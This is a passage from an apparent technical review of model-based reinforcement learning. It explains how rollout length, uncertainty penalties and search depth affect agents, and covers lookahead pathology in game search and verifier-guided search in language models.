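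The agent seeks out whichever states it overvalues most, so a small initial error can grow without limit. On one walking task, the value estimates passed 10 billion. With γ = 0.99, values that large would require rewards of about 100 million per step, but the simulated rewards averaged about 4, the same as the real ones. Errors in the model's predicted rewards therefore can't explain such large estimates.

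To test the explanation, Sims and colleagues built a simple world in which the agent moves around a plane. The model was exact, but each rollout lasted 10 steps, while a full episode lasted 30. The agent improved at first, then began to aim for states it had never tried, and finally ignored the rewards and headed for an arbitrary point at the edge of its reach. When the researchers supplied correct values for only the edge-of-reach states, which made up 0.4% of the states that came up in training, the agent learned the task.

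Earlier methods worked because their uncertainty penalties happened to discourage edge-of-reach states. These states tend to be far from the recorded data, where the model is least certain. As models improve, the penalty shrinks and no longer discourages them.

RAVL instead trains ten or more value networks and uses the lowest of their estimates for the next state. Their estimates tend to be similar for states they have trained on and vary more for other states, so the lowest estimate for an edge-of-reach state is usually low enough that the agent avoids that state. With a learned model, RAVL did about as well as the best earlier methods. Sims and colleagues note that the models for these benchmarks are very accurate, so value errors mattered more than model errors. With a less accurate model, a designer may need to guard against both kinds of error.

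An agent that keeps collecting real experience has some protection against overvaluing a state, because it can go there and discover the mistake. For agents that can't collect more, longer rollouts are another remedy, since they leave fewer states that the agent can reach only at the end of a rollout. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) takes this approach, continuing each rollout until measured uncertainty gets too high. In either case, a designer who improves the model should also reconsider the rollout length, because the old length may be too short for the new model.

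### Predicting several actions at once

An agent can also simulate further ahead without making more predictions. Park and colleagues train a model that takes the current state and a block of planned actions and predicts the state at the end of the block. For a warehouse, the model would take today's stock and the orders planned for the next ten days and predict the stock ten days from now. With blocks of ten actions, the agent can simulate 100 steps in ten predictions instead of 100.

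Predicting ten steps at once helps whenever that single prediction is more accurate than ten one-step predictions in a row. The model adds a new error only once per ten-step block, and it makes fewer predictions from states that are already wrong. An unstable system still magnifies existing errors. If they grow by 10% per step, an error at the start of a block can be 2.6 times as large at the end.

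Park and colleagues favor long rollouts because value errors build up each time the agent bases one estimate on another. Linking the first state to the last in a 3,000-step task takes 3,000 such estimates with one-step rollouts but only 30 with 100-step rollouts.

MAC is a method that learns from recorded data. It trains one network to imitate the blocks of actions in the data. To choose what to do, it draws several blocks from that network and picks the one with the highest estimated value. On a task in which a robot arm rearranges eight cubes, MAC succeeded 30% of the time. Every earlier model-based method scored zero, and the best method without a model scored 19%. On a large button puzzle, MAC scored 99%, compared with 1% or less for the other model-based methods and 91% for the best method without a model.

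Some of this success comes from the way MAC chooses actions. When the researchers kept the block model but trained the policy in a more standard way, success on an easier task with two cubes fell from 50% to 2%. They also compared blocks of 1, 5, 10 and 25 actions. Longer blocks reduced prediction error over 100 steps, while the one-step model's error kept growing. Among blocks of 1, 5 and 10, at the same total rollout length, the more accurate models also led to better policies. Blocks of 25 had even lower prediction error, but the agent did worse with them.

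Park and colleagues explain that the number of possible blocks grows exponentially with their length, which makes it harder to learn which ones are good. A long block also prevents the simulated agent from reacting until the block ends. So the model that is most accurate over 100 steps is not necessarily the best one for planning, and a designer should compare block lengths by how well the resulting agent performs.

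MAC failed completely at steering a humanoid robot through a giant maze, where the best method without a model succeeded 82% of the time. Park and colleagues blame the robot's contact with the ground, which is hard to predict and makes its movement change abruptly.

Song and colleagues apply blocks to humanoid robots that learn by practising in simulation. Their method, CMPO, predicts every state in a block with one call to the model. The agent then improves its policy by calculating how small changes to the planned actions would change the predicted result. With a one-step model, that calculation has to pass back through every prediction in turn, which can make it unstable. Across 19 tasks, CMPO did better on average than the established methods the researchers compared it with. When they replaced the block model with a one-step model but kept the block policy, the score for walking fell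 from 954 to 22. Unstable training probably explains more of this drop than prediction error does, since the blocks in those experiments were only three steps long.

CMPO also took about half as long to train as TD-MPC2, a leading method that searches for a plan before every action, and it chose each action in about 1.4 milliseconds instead of 41. A real four-legged robot controlled by CMPO stood on two legs for 20 seconds in seven of ten trials, compared with four of ten under SAC, though ten trials each are too few to be confident of a difference.

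CMPO did best with blocks of two and four steps and got worse at five. Song and colleagues found that the block model's own error rises with block length, because predicting five steps directly is harder than predicting two. MAC could use blocks of ten, but mainly on robot-arm tasks, with up to 100 million recorded steps to learn from.

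## Penalising uncertain predictions and stopping where the model is unsure

An agent with a fixed rollout length simulates equally far from every state, even though its model may be accurate for hundreds of steps from one state and wrong on the first step from another. In the warehouse, it would simulate a new snack with two weeks of records as far ahead as table salt with ten years. With an uncertainty penalty or an uncertainty-based stopping rule, the agent can treat the two products differently.

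### Measuring uncertainty by disagreement

Disagreement among models can measure uncertainty because each neural network trains on the same data from a different random starting point. Where data is plentiful, the networks all fit it and make similar predictions. Where data is scarce, their predictions depend mostly on the starting points and spread out. Suppose five networks predict tomorrow's sales. For salt, they predict 19, 20, 20, 20 and 21 units, a standard deviation of 0.6. For the snack, the predictions are 5, 12, 20, 31 and 42 units, a standard deviation of 13.

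In *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, Ni, Derman and colleagues trained networks on the payouts of one slot machine and had them predict the payout of a second machine that never appeared in the data. The networks' predictions differed from one another about ten times as much for the second machine as for the first.

Most such networks also predict how much the outcome will vary by chance. The total variance of the combined forecast is the average of the networks' predicted variances, plus the variance of their central predictions. If daily salt sales vary with a standard deviation of 5 units, the total variance is 25 from chance plus 0.4 from differences between the networks' central predictions. More data would shrink the 0.4 but not the 25. An agent that avoided high total variance would therefore avoid products with erratic demand,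 even if its networks predicted the amount of variation exactly.

### When disagreement misleads

In *Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lu, Ball and colleagues (2021) compared six measures of uncertainty on simulated robots. The simulators were deterministic, so any spread a network predicted came from its own errors, and total variance was a reasonable measure. The states that matter most are those a policy reaches by exploiting the model's mistakes. To test the measures on such states, the researchers trained policies in a learned model and picked the five whose reward the model overestimated most. They ran these policies in the model, loaded each state and action into the exact simulator, and compared the simulator's next state with the model's.

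The square root of the total variance was among the best measures. On Hopper, the one-legged robot, it ranked these steps by their true error about as well as it ranked ordinary recorded steps. The rank correlation was 0.79 on these steps, where 1 is a perfect ranking. On HalfCheetah, a two-legged running robot, the correlation fell from 0.82 on recorded steps to 0.61. The largest gap between any two networks' predictions did nearly as well. Two measures from earlier research were almost unrelated to the true error on HalfCheetah.

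These policies were not penalised for visiting uncertain states. A planner that is penalised for uncertainty will favour states with high predicted reward and low measured uncertainty, and some of those predictions will be wrong even though their measured uncertainty is low. The optimizer's curse therefore applies to the uncertainty estimate as well as to the predicted reward.

Networks can also agree about states far from the data. Lu and colleagues tested how well the measures picked out the 5% of steps with the largest errors and the 5% furthest from any recorded step. The standard deviation was higher for a step with one of the largest errors than for a randomly chosen other step 91% of the time, and higher for one of the most distant steps 83% of the time. Some of this agreement is justified, because a network can make correct predictions for a state it has never seen. But the networks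 may share a mistake. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Safe World Models*, imagine a robot whose internal record of the scene loses track of an obstacle, so its model predicts a clear path. Training five networks on the same record wouldn't help, because all five would make the same prediction.

A designer can partly calibrate the measure by holding back some of the data and comparing disagreement with the actual error. If predictions with a disagreement of 5 units are wrong by 10 on average, the designer should double the measure. Held-back data is better for this if it was recorded under a different policy from the training data, since the agent's new policy will also differ from the old one.

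### A penalty that guarantees a minimum reward

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) subtracts a penalty from each simulated reward in proportion to the model's estimated error. The paper shows that if the penalty is large enough, a policy's total simulated reward after the penalty can't exceed what the policy would really earn.

To see why, imagine a rollout whose first t steps follow the model and whose remaining steps happen in the real world. With t = 0 the whole rollout is real, and as t grows it becomes entirely simulated. Going from t to t + 1 replaces one real transition with a simulated one. Let G_t be the resulting change in the expected real value of the next state. Adding up all the replacements gives

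predicted return − real return = γ·(G_0 + γG_1 + γ²G_2 + …)

The agent can't calculate G_t, because it depends on real values, but it can limit it. If each reward lies between 0 and M, no state is worth more than M/(1−γ). If the model's probability for any event at the next step is off by at most u_t, then G_t is at most u_t·M/(1−γ). The real return is therefore at least the discounted sum of

r_t − λu_t, where λ = γM/(1−γ)

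The penalty should therefore grow with both the model's error and the effective horizon, because a wrong prediction puts all later reward at risk. Suppose the warehouse earns at most $60 a day and the model is wrong by 1% at each step. With γ = 0.9, the penalty is about $5 a day. With γ = 0.99, it is about $59 a day, which cancels nearly all the profit. Like the value-error bound for random worlds, this penalty treats every error as if it lost all later reward, so it is usually far too pessimistic.

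Yu and colleagues also prove a limit on how much the agent can lose by being cautious. The policy it picks does worse than any other policy by at most 2λ times the discounted sum of errors along the other policy's simulated rollouts. The factor of 2 arises because the model's estimate of the other policy's value may already be too low, and the penalty lowers it further. The agent should therefore do almost as well as the policy that collected the data, since the model is usually accurate for that policy. It can do much better if the model is also accurate for a better policy.

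Unlike a lower discount factor, the penalty also steers the agent away from untried actions, such as an order far larger than any in the warehouse's records.

Nobody knows the true error in practice, so MOPO uses the largest standard deviation that any of its networks predicts, which measures predicted spread, not disagreement between the networks. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that this measure has no guarantee. They chose λ by hand, noting that λ should be larger if the measure underestimates the error and smaller if it overestimates it.

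MOPO was tested on D4RL, a standard collection of recorded data. The locomotion tasks cover HalfCheetah, Hopper and a walking robot called Walker2d, each with four datasets from policies of different quality. A score of 0 matches a random policy and 100 roughly matches an expert. MOPO averaged 37 over the 12 datasets, compared with 24 for MBPO, which is nearly the same method without the penalty. MOPO scored higher on 11 of the 12.

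The penalty also left the agent free to do something new. In another test, the data came from a robot learning to run, but the researchers rewarded the agent for jumping as well. MOPO scored 4,017, compared with 1,809 for the best recorded episode and 2,971 for MBPO.

### Ending the episode in unknown regions

MOReL, which Kidambi, Rajeswaran and colleagues developed at the same time as MOPO, uses a hard limit. If the networks disagree by more than a threshold, the simulated episode ends with a large penalty, so the agent learns to stay where its model is reliable.

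MOPO and MOReL treat a brief risk differently. Suppose a plan starts with a trial order of the new snack, whose sales the model can't predict, and then earns an extra $50 a day for 100 days. If MOPO subtracts $200 for the uncertain first day, the plan still looks good. MOReL ends the simulation on the first day with a heavy loss, so the agent never places the order. But MOPO is more vulnerable to underestimating uncertainty, because the agent counts all the imaginary profit that follows an error.

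An agent that truncates a rollout needs a value estimate for the uncertain region, and that estimate may be far too high. Ending the episode with a fixed loss removes this need. Ni and colleagues give this as the reason MOReL could use rollouts of up to 500 steps despite severe compounding error in its model, while MOPO used rollouts of one to five steps.

*A Clean Slate for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes a framework that can combine MOPO's penalty for uncertain predictions with MOReL's rule for stopping where the model is unsure.

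### Penalties and longer rollouts

If a penalty cancels the reward an agent would gain from model errors, longer rollouts should become safer. Lu and colleagues tested this with 20-step rollouts on every D4RL locomotion dataset. They used the total standard deviation as the penalty and adjusted its weight automatically during training. The average score was 49, compared with 34 for their own runs of MOPO, even though those runs used settings chosen separately for each task.

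They then used an automatic search to find the best rollout length, penalty weight, uncertainty measure and number of networks for each dataset. The average score rose to 65. On half of the datasets, the search chose rollouts of 37 to 47 steps. The largest gain was on a Hopper dataset that mixes medium and expert behaviour, where the score rose from 25 to 106 with 43-step rollouts and a penalty weight of 39, compared with the weights of 1 or 5 used in MOPO.

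Lu and colleagues summarise this as a case for longer rollouts with larger penalties, but long rollouts did not always come with large penalties. On two of the datasets where the search chose 37-step rollouts, the penalty weight was only about 1. The weights are hard to compare because the search used measures of uncertainty with different scales. The scale can even depend on the number of networks. MOPO's measure takes the largest value from any network, so adding networks tends to increase the penalty, while the standard deviation changes little.

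Long rollouts may have worked because errors came in bursts. In the Hopper simulations, the error sometimes jumped and then fell back, rather than growing steadily with distance from the data. A penalty can cancel a few bad steps and leave the rest of the rollout useful. But this error is the difference between the model's next state and the correct next state from the same simulated state, so it can be small even when the simulation has drifted far from what would have happened. This may not matter much for learning a policy. An agent can learn what to do with 80 units of stock from a simulated warehouse that has 80, even if the real warehouse would have had 50.

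Much longer rollouts also seem to need a strong penalty. ADM-v2, a 2026 method by Lin and colleagues, simulates entire episodes of 1,000 steps. Ni and colleagues report that its long rollouts helped most with a strong penalty and could do harm with a weak one.

### Setting the depth state by state

AdaMVE, the method from *Learning to Combat Compounding-Error* (Xiao, Wu and colleagues, 2019) that plans further ahead where less model error builds up, learns that error from experience. Xiao and colleagues prove that the error in a value estimate from an h-step rollout is at most a constant times the discounted sum of the model's one-step errors along the way. This sum has the same form as a sum of rewards, so the agent can learn it with temporal-difference learning, treating the model's error as if it were a reward:

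E(s, h) = (error of the next prediction) + γ·E(s′, h − 1)

Here s′ is the next real state. The agent calculates these errors from transitions it has already recorded, so it needs no extra data.

Xiao and colleagues couldn't set a fixed limit on E because the constant in their bound is unknown. AdaMVE therefore simulates to every depth from 0 to a maximum and takes a weighted average of the resulting value estimates. The weight on depth h is proportional to e^(−E(s,h)/τ), and the designer chooses τ. Suppose the maximum is three days and τ = 2. If the learned errors for the snack are 0, 1, 3 and 6 at depths 0 to 3, the average depth is about 0.6 days. If the errors for salt are 0, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, the average depth is about 1.4 days. One drawback is that even a perfect model gets an average depth of only half the maximum.

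In one experiment, an agent in a four-room maze had a model that was perfect in three rooms and completely wrong in the fourth. The agent learned to use short rollouts in the fourth room and longer ones elsewhere, and it did better than an agent with no model. With a fixed rollout depth, the value estimates diverged.

AdaMVE compares its model's predictions with real outcomes, so it can detect a mistake that all five networks share. It can't make this comparison in states the agent has never visited, where disagreement between the networks gives at least some warning.

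Other methods end a rollout when disagreement passes a threshold. MACURA, by Frauenknecht, Eisele and colleagues (2024), is designed for agents that keep collecting real experience. According to Ni and colleagues, it sets the threshold at the 95th percentile of disagreement among the first predictions of the current rollouts. These predictions start from real states, so they show how much disagreement is normal. MACURA also stops any rollout that reaches ten steps. A successor, Infoprop, also counts the uncertainty accumulated along the rollout and allows about 50 steps.

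*Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty* (Zymla, Thiele and Pitz, 2026) applies the same idea to training the model itself. The model learns by feeding its own predictions back in for up to 32 steps. Early in training the later predictions are nearly worthless, so the method stops each rollout when disagreement passes a threshold and allows longer rollouts as the model improves. On recordings of a simulated four-legged robot, it reached the same accuracy as training with a fixed 32 steps while simulating about 72% fewer steps. Its final error was 8% lower over 32 steps and 9% lower over 160.

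Zymla and colleagues repeated the training with the same sequence of rollout lengths but without measuring uncertainty, and the model was just as accurate. The benefit therefore came from starting with short rollouts and lengthening them, and disagreement was useful only for finding a good schedule. The more efficient training also made no clear difference to the policies that agents later learned in the model. The study is good evidence that this training saves computation, but it doesn't show that agents should plan less far ahead when disagreement is high.

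### Long rollouts without a penalty

When the data come from a poor policy, penalties and hard limits discourage the agent from trying anything better. Ni and colleagues show this with the two slot machines. The machine in the data pays out half the time, and nobody has tried the other. An agent with a large enough penalty always plays the first machine, while one without a penalty briefly tries the second and then picks whichever seems better. Over 100 plays, trying the second machine loses a little if it is worse and gains a lot if it is much better.

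Their method, NEUBAY, applies this to harder tasks. It trains 100 networks and treats each one as a possible version of the real world. The agent picks one network at random for each rollout and uses it throughout. The agent tries to maximise its average reward over all the networks, rather than its reward under the worst one. The policy has a memory, so the agent can work out from recent experience which version it is in and adapt.

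Rollouts start from recorded states and stop only when the episode ends or the networks disagree more than they do on any recorded step. If a rollout stops because of disagreement, the agent uses its value estimate for the remaining return.

This allows very long rollouts. In 21 of the 23 tasks with 1,000-step episodes, the 75th percentile of rollout length was between 64 and 512 steps, depending on the task, and the longest rollout lasted between 256 and 1,000 steps. To keep them stable, Ni and colleagues rescale the signals inside each network to a fixed size. This limits how much the predicted state can change in one step, so its distance from the starting point can grow at most linearly with the number of steps, rather than exponentially. The error in the worst rollouts exploded in 16 of 18 tests without this rescaling and in none with it.

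NEUBAY averaged 80.1 on the 12 D4RL locomotion datasets. The table shows the effect of changing one setting at a time. The averages for fixed lengths are calculated from the published score for each dataset.

| Change to NEUBAY | Average score |
|---|---|
| None | 80.1 |
| Stop at the level that 99.9% of recorded steps stay below | 69.6 |
| Stop at the level that 99% stay below | 45.1 |
| Stop at the level that 90% stay below | 22.5 |
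| Always simulate 256 steps | 70.6 |
| Always simulate 10 steps | 24.8 |
| Always simulate 3 steps | 14.8 |
| Add a penalty with a weight of 0.2 | 80.4 |
| Add a penalty with a weight of 1 | 73.1 |
| Add a penalty with a weight of 5 | 57.4 |
| Use 20 networks | 71.6 |
| Use 5 networks | 65.9 |

The 90% threshold usually ended rollouts after one to ten steps, about as long as the rollouts in many earlier methods. Across the 28 datasets in this comparison, which included other robots and mazes, that threshold reduced 16 scores to 5 or less.

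The long rollouts mattered more than the memory. An agent that reacted only to the current state still averaged 75.8 on the locomotion tasks. But in the mazes, removing the memory cut the average score from 43.2 to 1.3, probably because an agent needs memory to work out the layout.

### Why stopping early inflated the value estimates

The tighter thresholds did a lot of damage, even though they kept the agent closer to states where the networks agreed, which should have made its simulated steps more accurate. The likely reason is that the agent had to rely on its value estimate every time a rollout stopped.

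With γ = 0.99, the value estimate keeps 90% of its weight after 10 simulated steps, 53% after 64 and 8% after 256, so simulated rewards replace most of the estimate only in a long rollout.

The value estimate also tends to be too high, because the agent picks the actions it overvalues. As with the edge-of-reach states, the agent may never correct the inflated estimates, and NEUBAY has no penalty to counteract them.

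The experiments support this explanation. With the tighter thresholds, the agent's value estimates for recorded states were much higher than the reward it actually earned. The collapse doesn't depend on the method used to learn those estimates. When the researchers switched to a more standard method, the average on the locomotion tasks fell to about 70 with the usual threshold and to about 24 with the 90% threshold.

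NEUBAY still includes some caution, though. It usually trains ten value networks and uses the lower of two of their estimates, which reduces overvaluation. The drop from 80 to 70 suggests that this helped, but much less than the long rollouts did.

### Where a penalty still helps

Other methods do better than NEUBAY on average. On the locomotion tasks, the best rival, VIPO, scored 83.6. On NeoRL, a collection with similar robots but less varied data, VIPO scored 73.3 and NEUBAY 64.7. In the mazes, the best model-based method scored 64.9 and NEUBAY about 29. NEUBAY had the highest average score on 7 of 33 datasets, and its lead was statistically significant on 3 of them.

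The method was weakest on narrow data, recorded from policies that do much the same thing every time. It was among the best methods on only 3 of 15 such datasets, compared with 5 of 11 from poor policies and 5 of 7 with moderately varied data. Narrow data may give the networks too little information about other behaviour, and 100 networks may not represent all the ways the real world could differ.

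A penalty helped a great deal on some datasets and hurt on others. A weight of 0.2 raised the score on Hopper's medium dataset from 54.2 to 105.8 but lowered the score on Walker2d's medium dataset from 106.4 to 77.9. These gains and losses cancelled out, so the average barely changed. The best weight also varied, from 0.04 for a Hopper robot with random data to 1 for a robot hand that had to turn a pen. In the mazes, where the data were mostly narrow, every penalty made the results worse.

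A designer with only recorded data would find it hard to choose between these options. As is common in this field, Ni and colleagues tuned two of NEUBAY's settings for each dataset by testing the finished agent in the real simulator. A warehouse can't run 15 versions of its ordering policy for a year to find the best one. If a mistake would be very serious, Ni and colleagues suggest restoring the penalty, since an agent without one will sometimes try an unfamiliar action to see what happens.

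### When a worse model needs shorter rollouts

The rule "worse model, shorter rollouts" depends on the agent having something better to use after the rollout ends. With γ = 0.99, the agent should simulate until its forecast of daily profit is off by 1% of the error in its value estimate, as calculated in the previous section. For salt, that limit is $10 if the value estimate is off by $1,000. For the snack, the forecast may be off by $50 from the first day, but if the value estimate is off by $20,000, the agent should keep simulating until the forecast is off by $200. The agent should therefore simulate further for the snack than for salt, even though its model of the snack is worse.

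This situation is probably common, because a shortage of data worsens both the value estimate and the model. The rule is safer if the agent can correct its value estimates, for example by collecting real experience, or if a penalty keeps them from growing too large. MOBILE, which combines short rollouts with a penalty, averaged 80.0 on the same locomotion tasks where NEUBAY, which uses long rollouts without a penalty, averaged 80.1. Both approaches can therefore work well, but short rollouts failed badly without a penalty or some other check on the value estimate.

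Model error still limits how far an agent should simulate. NEUBAY did about ten points better when it stopped at unfamiliar states than when it always simulated 256 steps, and on Walker2d's medium dataset the difference was 46 points. So a designer with a poor model should first check where its errors are. If they are concentrated in a few unfamiliar states, the agent can stop at those states and run long simulations elsewhere. If the model is poor everywhere, disagreement won't reveal a safe region, and the designer has to decide whether the value estimate is any better.

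Nearly all of this evidence comes from simulated robots that respond the same way every time. In a warehouse, networks have to distinguish uncertainty caused by limited data from the ordinary randomness of sales, and two weeks of snack sales may not be enough to do that.

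## When searching deeper leads to worse choices

A chess program has the exact rules, so it can simulate moves without model error. But it usually has to stop searching before the game ends and estimate who is winning. If those estimates are noisy, searching more moves ahead can make its choices worse.

### Minimax search and its failure

The standard method for two-player games is minimax search. The program lists every sequence of moves up to a chosen depth and scores the final positions with an evaluation function, which estimates how good each one is for the program. It then works backwards, assuming it will pick the highest score on its own turns and the opponent will pick the lowest. Suppose one move allows replies worth −5 and 2, and another allows replies worth 3 and 1. The opponent would choose the reply worth −5 after the first move and the reply worth 1 after the second, so the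 program should play the second move.

Around 1980, Donald Beal and Dana Nau independently analysed deeper search and found that it could do harm. Beal (1999), in *The Nature of Minimax Search*, reprints his analysis, which assumes that every position is a win or a loss and that the evaluation function misjudges a small share of them at random. Each extra move of search then roughly doubles the chance of misjudging the current position when every position has ten available moves, and nearly triples it when every position has 40.

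Beal's result doesn't prove that play gets worse, because a program can misjudge a position and still choose the right move. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, Nau (1980) proved that searching deeper can make play worse. In an infinite class of artificial games, with almost any evaluation function, the chance of picking a correct move approaches that of a random choice as the search gets deeper, unless the search reaches the end of the game. This happens because the available moves increasingly get the same score, so the program has to guess. Researchers call this effect lookahead pathology.

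### A small example

Suppose every position offers two moves, and the evaluation function names the wrong winner 10% of the time, independently for each position. Zuckerman, Wilson and Nau (2018), in *Avoiding game-tree pathology in 2-player adversarial search*, work out how often the program misjudges a position if it looks one move further instead of scoring the position directly:

- If the player to move has two winning moves, the program has to misjudge both, which happens 1% of the time.
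- If one move wins and the other loses, it has to misjudge the winning move and get the losing one right, which happens 9% of the time.
- If both moves lose, misjudging either is enough, which happens 19% of the time.

Only lost positions get harder to judge, because a single overrated move makes them look like wins.

Now suppose the program has one winning and one losing move. If it scores the two resulting positions directly, it picks the wrong move 10% of the time, counting half of the ties as wrong. It may do worse if it looks one move further. After the winning move, both of the opponent's replies lose, so the program misjudges that position 19% of the time. If the losing move leaves the opponent with one good reply and one bad one, the program misjudges that position 9% of the time. It then picks the wrong move 14% of the time, the average of these two error rates.

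The table continues the calculation for two games. In one, a winning player always has one winning move and one losing move, as in the simplest of Nau's games. In the other, only the first move affects who wins.

| Moves searched | Wrong choices when later moves can change the winner | Wrong choices when the first move decides the game |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 14% | 10% |
| 3 | 17% | 2.8% |
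| 4 | 23% | 3.6% |
| 5 | 27% | 0.3% |
| 10 | 47% | under 0.1% |

When the first move decides the game, every position that follows has the same winner. Each evaluation is then another independent estimate of who wins, so the errors tend to cancel out.

### Why chess programs mostly escape

Beal and Nau were puzzled that chess programs clearly played better when they searched deeper. In 1982, Beal explained this by arguing that neighbouring positions in real games tend to have the same value. Beal calculated that, with 16 moves per position, search starts to reduce errors once about 30% of positions have moves that all lead to the same result. In the endgame of king and pawn against king, the corresponding figure was 70 to 80%, depending on where the pawn stood.

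*When is it better not to look ahead?* (Nau, Luštrek and colleagues, 2010) compared the main explanations. It found that pathology was most likely, and most severe, when there were many moves per position, little similarity between neighbouring positions, and few possible scores in the evaluation function. More moves give the program more chances to overrate one of them. Having few possible scores produces more ties, so the program guesses more often.

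Some features of chess work against pathology, though its dozens of moves per position should make it likely. A single move often changes the balance of a game very little, and chess programs use finely graded scores. A deep search also finds some checkmates, which don't need to be estimated.

According to Zuckerman and colleagues, the 2010 study found pathology in 5.5 to 9.2% of the chess endgame positions it tested, even though deeper search helped overall. In kalah, an African board game, deeper search led to worse choices throughout the game when there were enough moves to choose from. Pathology also occurs in problems without an opponent. It appeared in 19.7% of positions in the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle, and *Thinking Too Much* treats it as a practical problem for programs that find paths across maps.

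Zuckerman and colleagues propose a search that keeps an estimated error rate alongside each score. The program uses the direct evaluation wherever looking further would raise the error. In the example above, the error after the winning move would be 10% instead of 19%. In an artificial game where ordinary minimax got worse with depth, this method made over 20% more correct choices at a depth of seven moves. It also beat minimax at kalah at every depth tested. However, the method needs a realistic error rate. It also assumes that errors are independent, but a program that misjudges one position will often misjudge the next for the same reason. And because it can't use the standard shortcuts for skipping irrelevant moves, it can't search as deep in the same time.

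### Monte Carlo tree search

Many newer programs use Monte Carlo tree search, which explores promising moves more than others. Each simulation follows moves that have scored well or that the program has rarely tried, evaluates one new position, and adds the result to the running average of every position along the way. In *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search*, Nguyen and Ramanujan (2022) tested whether this method can also choose worse moves when it searches more.

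The researchers needed very large games in which they would always know the right move. Every position in these games is a win or a loss. A player in a lost position has only losing moves. In a won position, one randomly chosen move keeps the win, and each of the others turns it into a loss with a fixed probability, called the critical rate. The computer creates positions only when the search reaches them. To make the evaluations realistic, the researchers drew them from the scores that the chess program Stockfish gives to won and lost positions before it searches.

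The experiments used 500 generated games for each setting, mostly 50 moves deep, and compared searches of 10 to 100,000 simulations. With a critical rate of 1, where every wrong move loses, more search led to worse choices regardless of the number of moves per position, the evaluation function or the amount of exploration. At a rate of 0.9, the harm appeared mainly in games with many moves per position and in searches that explored more evenly, and at 0.5 it almost disappeared.

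Finely graded evaluations didn't prevent the effect, contrary to what the 2010 study would suggest. Even perfect evaluations may not prevent it. Nguyen and Ramanujan prove that with a critical rate of 1, a search that explores evenly enough gets worse even though it scores every position correctly. In their formulas, with two moves per position, all positions immediately after the right move are wins, and none are after the wrong one. Five moves later, 69% of positions are wins after the right move and 66% after the wrong one. An average over many such positions hardly distinguishes the two moves, because it includes moves that good players would never make.

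These games are harsher than most real ones, though parts of chess resemble them. In 40 to 50% of the chess positions the researchers sampled, more than 90% of the alternatives to the best move changed the likely winner. They did not test whether Monte Carlo search gets worse in those positions. They recommend that before using a program, designers plot its accuracy against its search budget, which would show whether more searching makes it less accurate.

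### Adding search to trained agents

When an agent has learned its value estimate from its own play, the estimate's errors usually differ from move to move. In *Improve Agents without Retraining*, Hallak, Dalal and colleagues (2021) took agents that played Atari games at a superhuman level and let them search up to four steps ahead in an exact simulator. The agents tried every sequence of actions, added up the real rewards and used their value estimate for the rewards after the last step searched.

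Adding search often lowered the agents' scores, sometimes to the level of random play, and the drop was worst with one step of search. In Breakout, where the player moves a paddle to return a ball, the agent with one-step search chose the same action as the original agent in only 18% of states. In one case the ball was falling to the left, and the original agent correctly moved left. The searching agent gave that action the lowest value and moved right.

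This happens because a trained agent mostly sees the results of its usual actions, so its value estimates after other actions are noisier. One measure of this error was 1.5 times as large for the other actions in Breakout and twice as large in the game Frostbite. Unequal noise makes the optimizer's curse favour the actions the agent knows least about. Hallak and colleagues suggest that deeper searches did less harm because exact rewards replaced more of the value estimate. But over four steps, this replacement should matter little if γ is close to 1.

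Their correction subtracts a penalty from every action except the agent's usual one. The penalty grows with the difference between the value estimates before and after a step. With this correction, scores rose steadily as search depth increased in all the games they tested, and at four steps they often more than doubled. Some of the gain may come from tuning, because the researchers also adjusted the size of the penalty. In Asteroids, plain search worked just as well.

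Agents that searched throughout their training didn't need the correction, because they learned the values of the states their searches reached. After two days of training on the same hardware, an Asteroids agent scored 2,093 with one step of search and 17,929 with four.

In *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning*, Hamrick, Friesen and colleagues (2020) tested how much search depth matters for MuZero, an agent that learns its own model and uses Monte Carlo tree search. Their eight tasks included Atari games, simulated robots, the box-pushing puzzle Sokoban and Go on a small board. Limiting the search depth in training made little difference in most tasks, and even in Sokoban and Go two steps were enough for reasonable play. Deep search helped in four tasks but hurt in Minipacman, a simple maze game.

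Search was more useful for learning than for choosing moves afterwards. On a scale where a random policy scores 0 and the full agent scores 100, an agent that searched only during training had a median score of 90. Giving trained agents many more simulations than usual, up to 625 per move, lowered the median by about 5 points. Replacing the learned model with the exact simulator raised the median by only about 2 points, although scores on Ms. Pacman more than doubled.

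Replacing Monte Carlo search with one that tried every action equally made performance collapse, even with the exact simulator. MuZero normally avoids this because its learned policy steers the search towards familiar actions. Before making an agent search more widely, a designer should therefore check the agent's value estimates for actions it seldom takes.

### Search guided by language model judges

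A language model can search too, by writing several possible next steps of a solution and continuing only those that a verifier, usually another trained model, scores highest. *Scaling Flaws of Verifier-Guided Search in Mathematical Reasoning* (Yu, Li and Wang, 2025) compared this method with writing several complete solutions independently. A problem counted as solved if at least one solution was correct.

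With one solution per problem, guided search did better, leading by 7 percentage points on the hardest level of a standard set of competition problems with one type of verifier. With 32 solutions, it was 24 points behind on that level and only 3 points behind on the easiest. In 77 to 89% of the failed searches with this verifier, the verifier discarded a partial solution that could still have led to the right answer.

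The comparison is biased towards independent solutions, since someone who doesn't know the answer would still have to pick the correct one out of 32. The researchers also varied how many solutions the program kept, not how far it looked ahead, and their models were far weaker than those of late 2026. But *When LLM Meets Tree Search* (2026), a survey published in August, still lists the quality of these scores as one of two main bottlenecks. *Unifying Tree Search Algorithm and Reward Design for LLM Reasoning* (2025) cites cases where elaborate tree search did worse than a single chain of reasoning.

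*Backtracking with Linear-in-Depth Search-Space Growth* (2026) describes verifiers that only judge whether the reasoning so far is correct. If language models behave like game programs, such coarse scores should make deep search riskier than graded scores would. But a better verifier won't always be enough. In *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025), models had to ask questions to solve puzzles, and the verifier often had only poor questions to choose from.

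### How evaluation error differs from model error

An agent with a wrong model and one with a wrong evaluation function both pick the most favourable of several noisy estimates, and both tend to be least accurate in states they rarely met in training. But model error accumulates at every simulated step, while evaluation error enters only where the search stops. A program that knows the rules can also remove evaluation error by searching to the end of the game. In the artificial games that Zuckerman and colleagues used, minimax got worse at intermediate depths but played perfectly once it could search all 11 moves. An agent with a wrong model can still choose badly after searching to the end.

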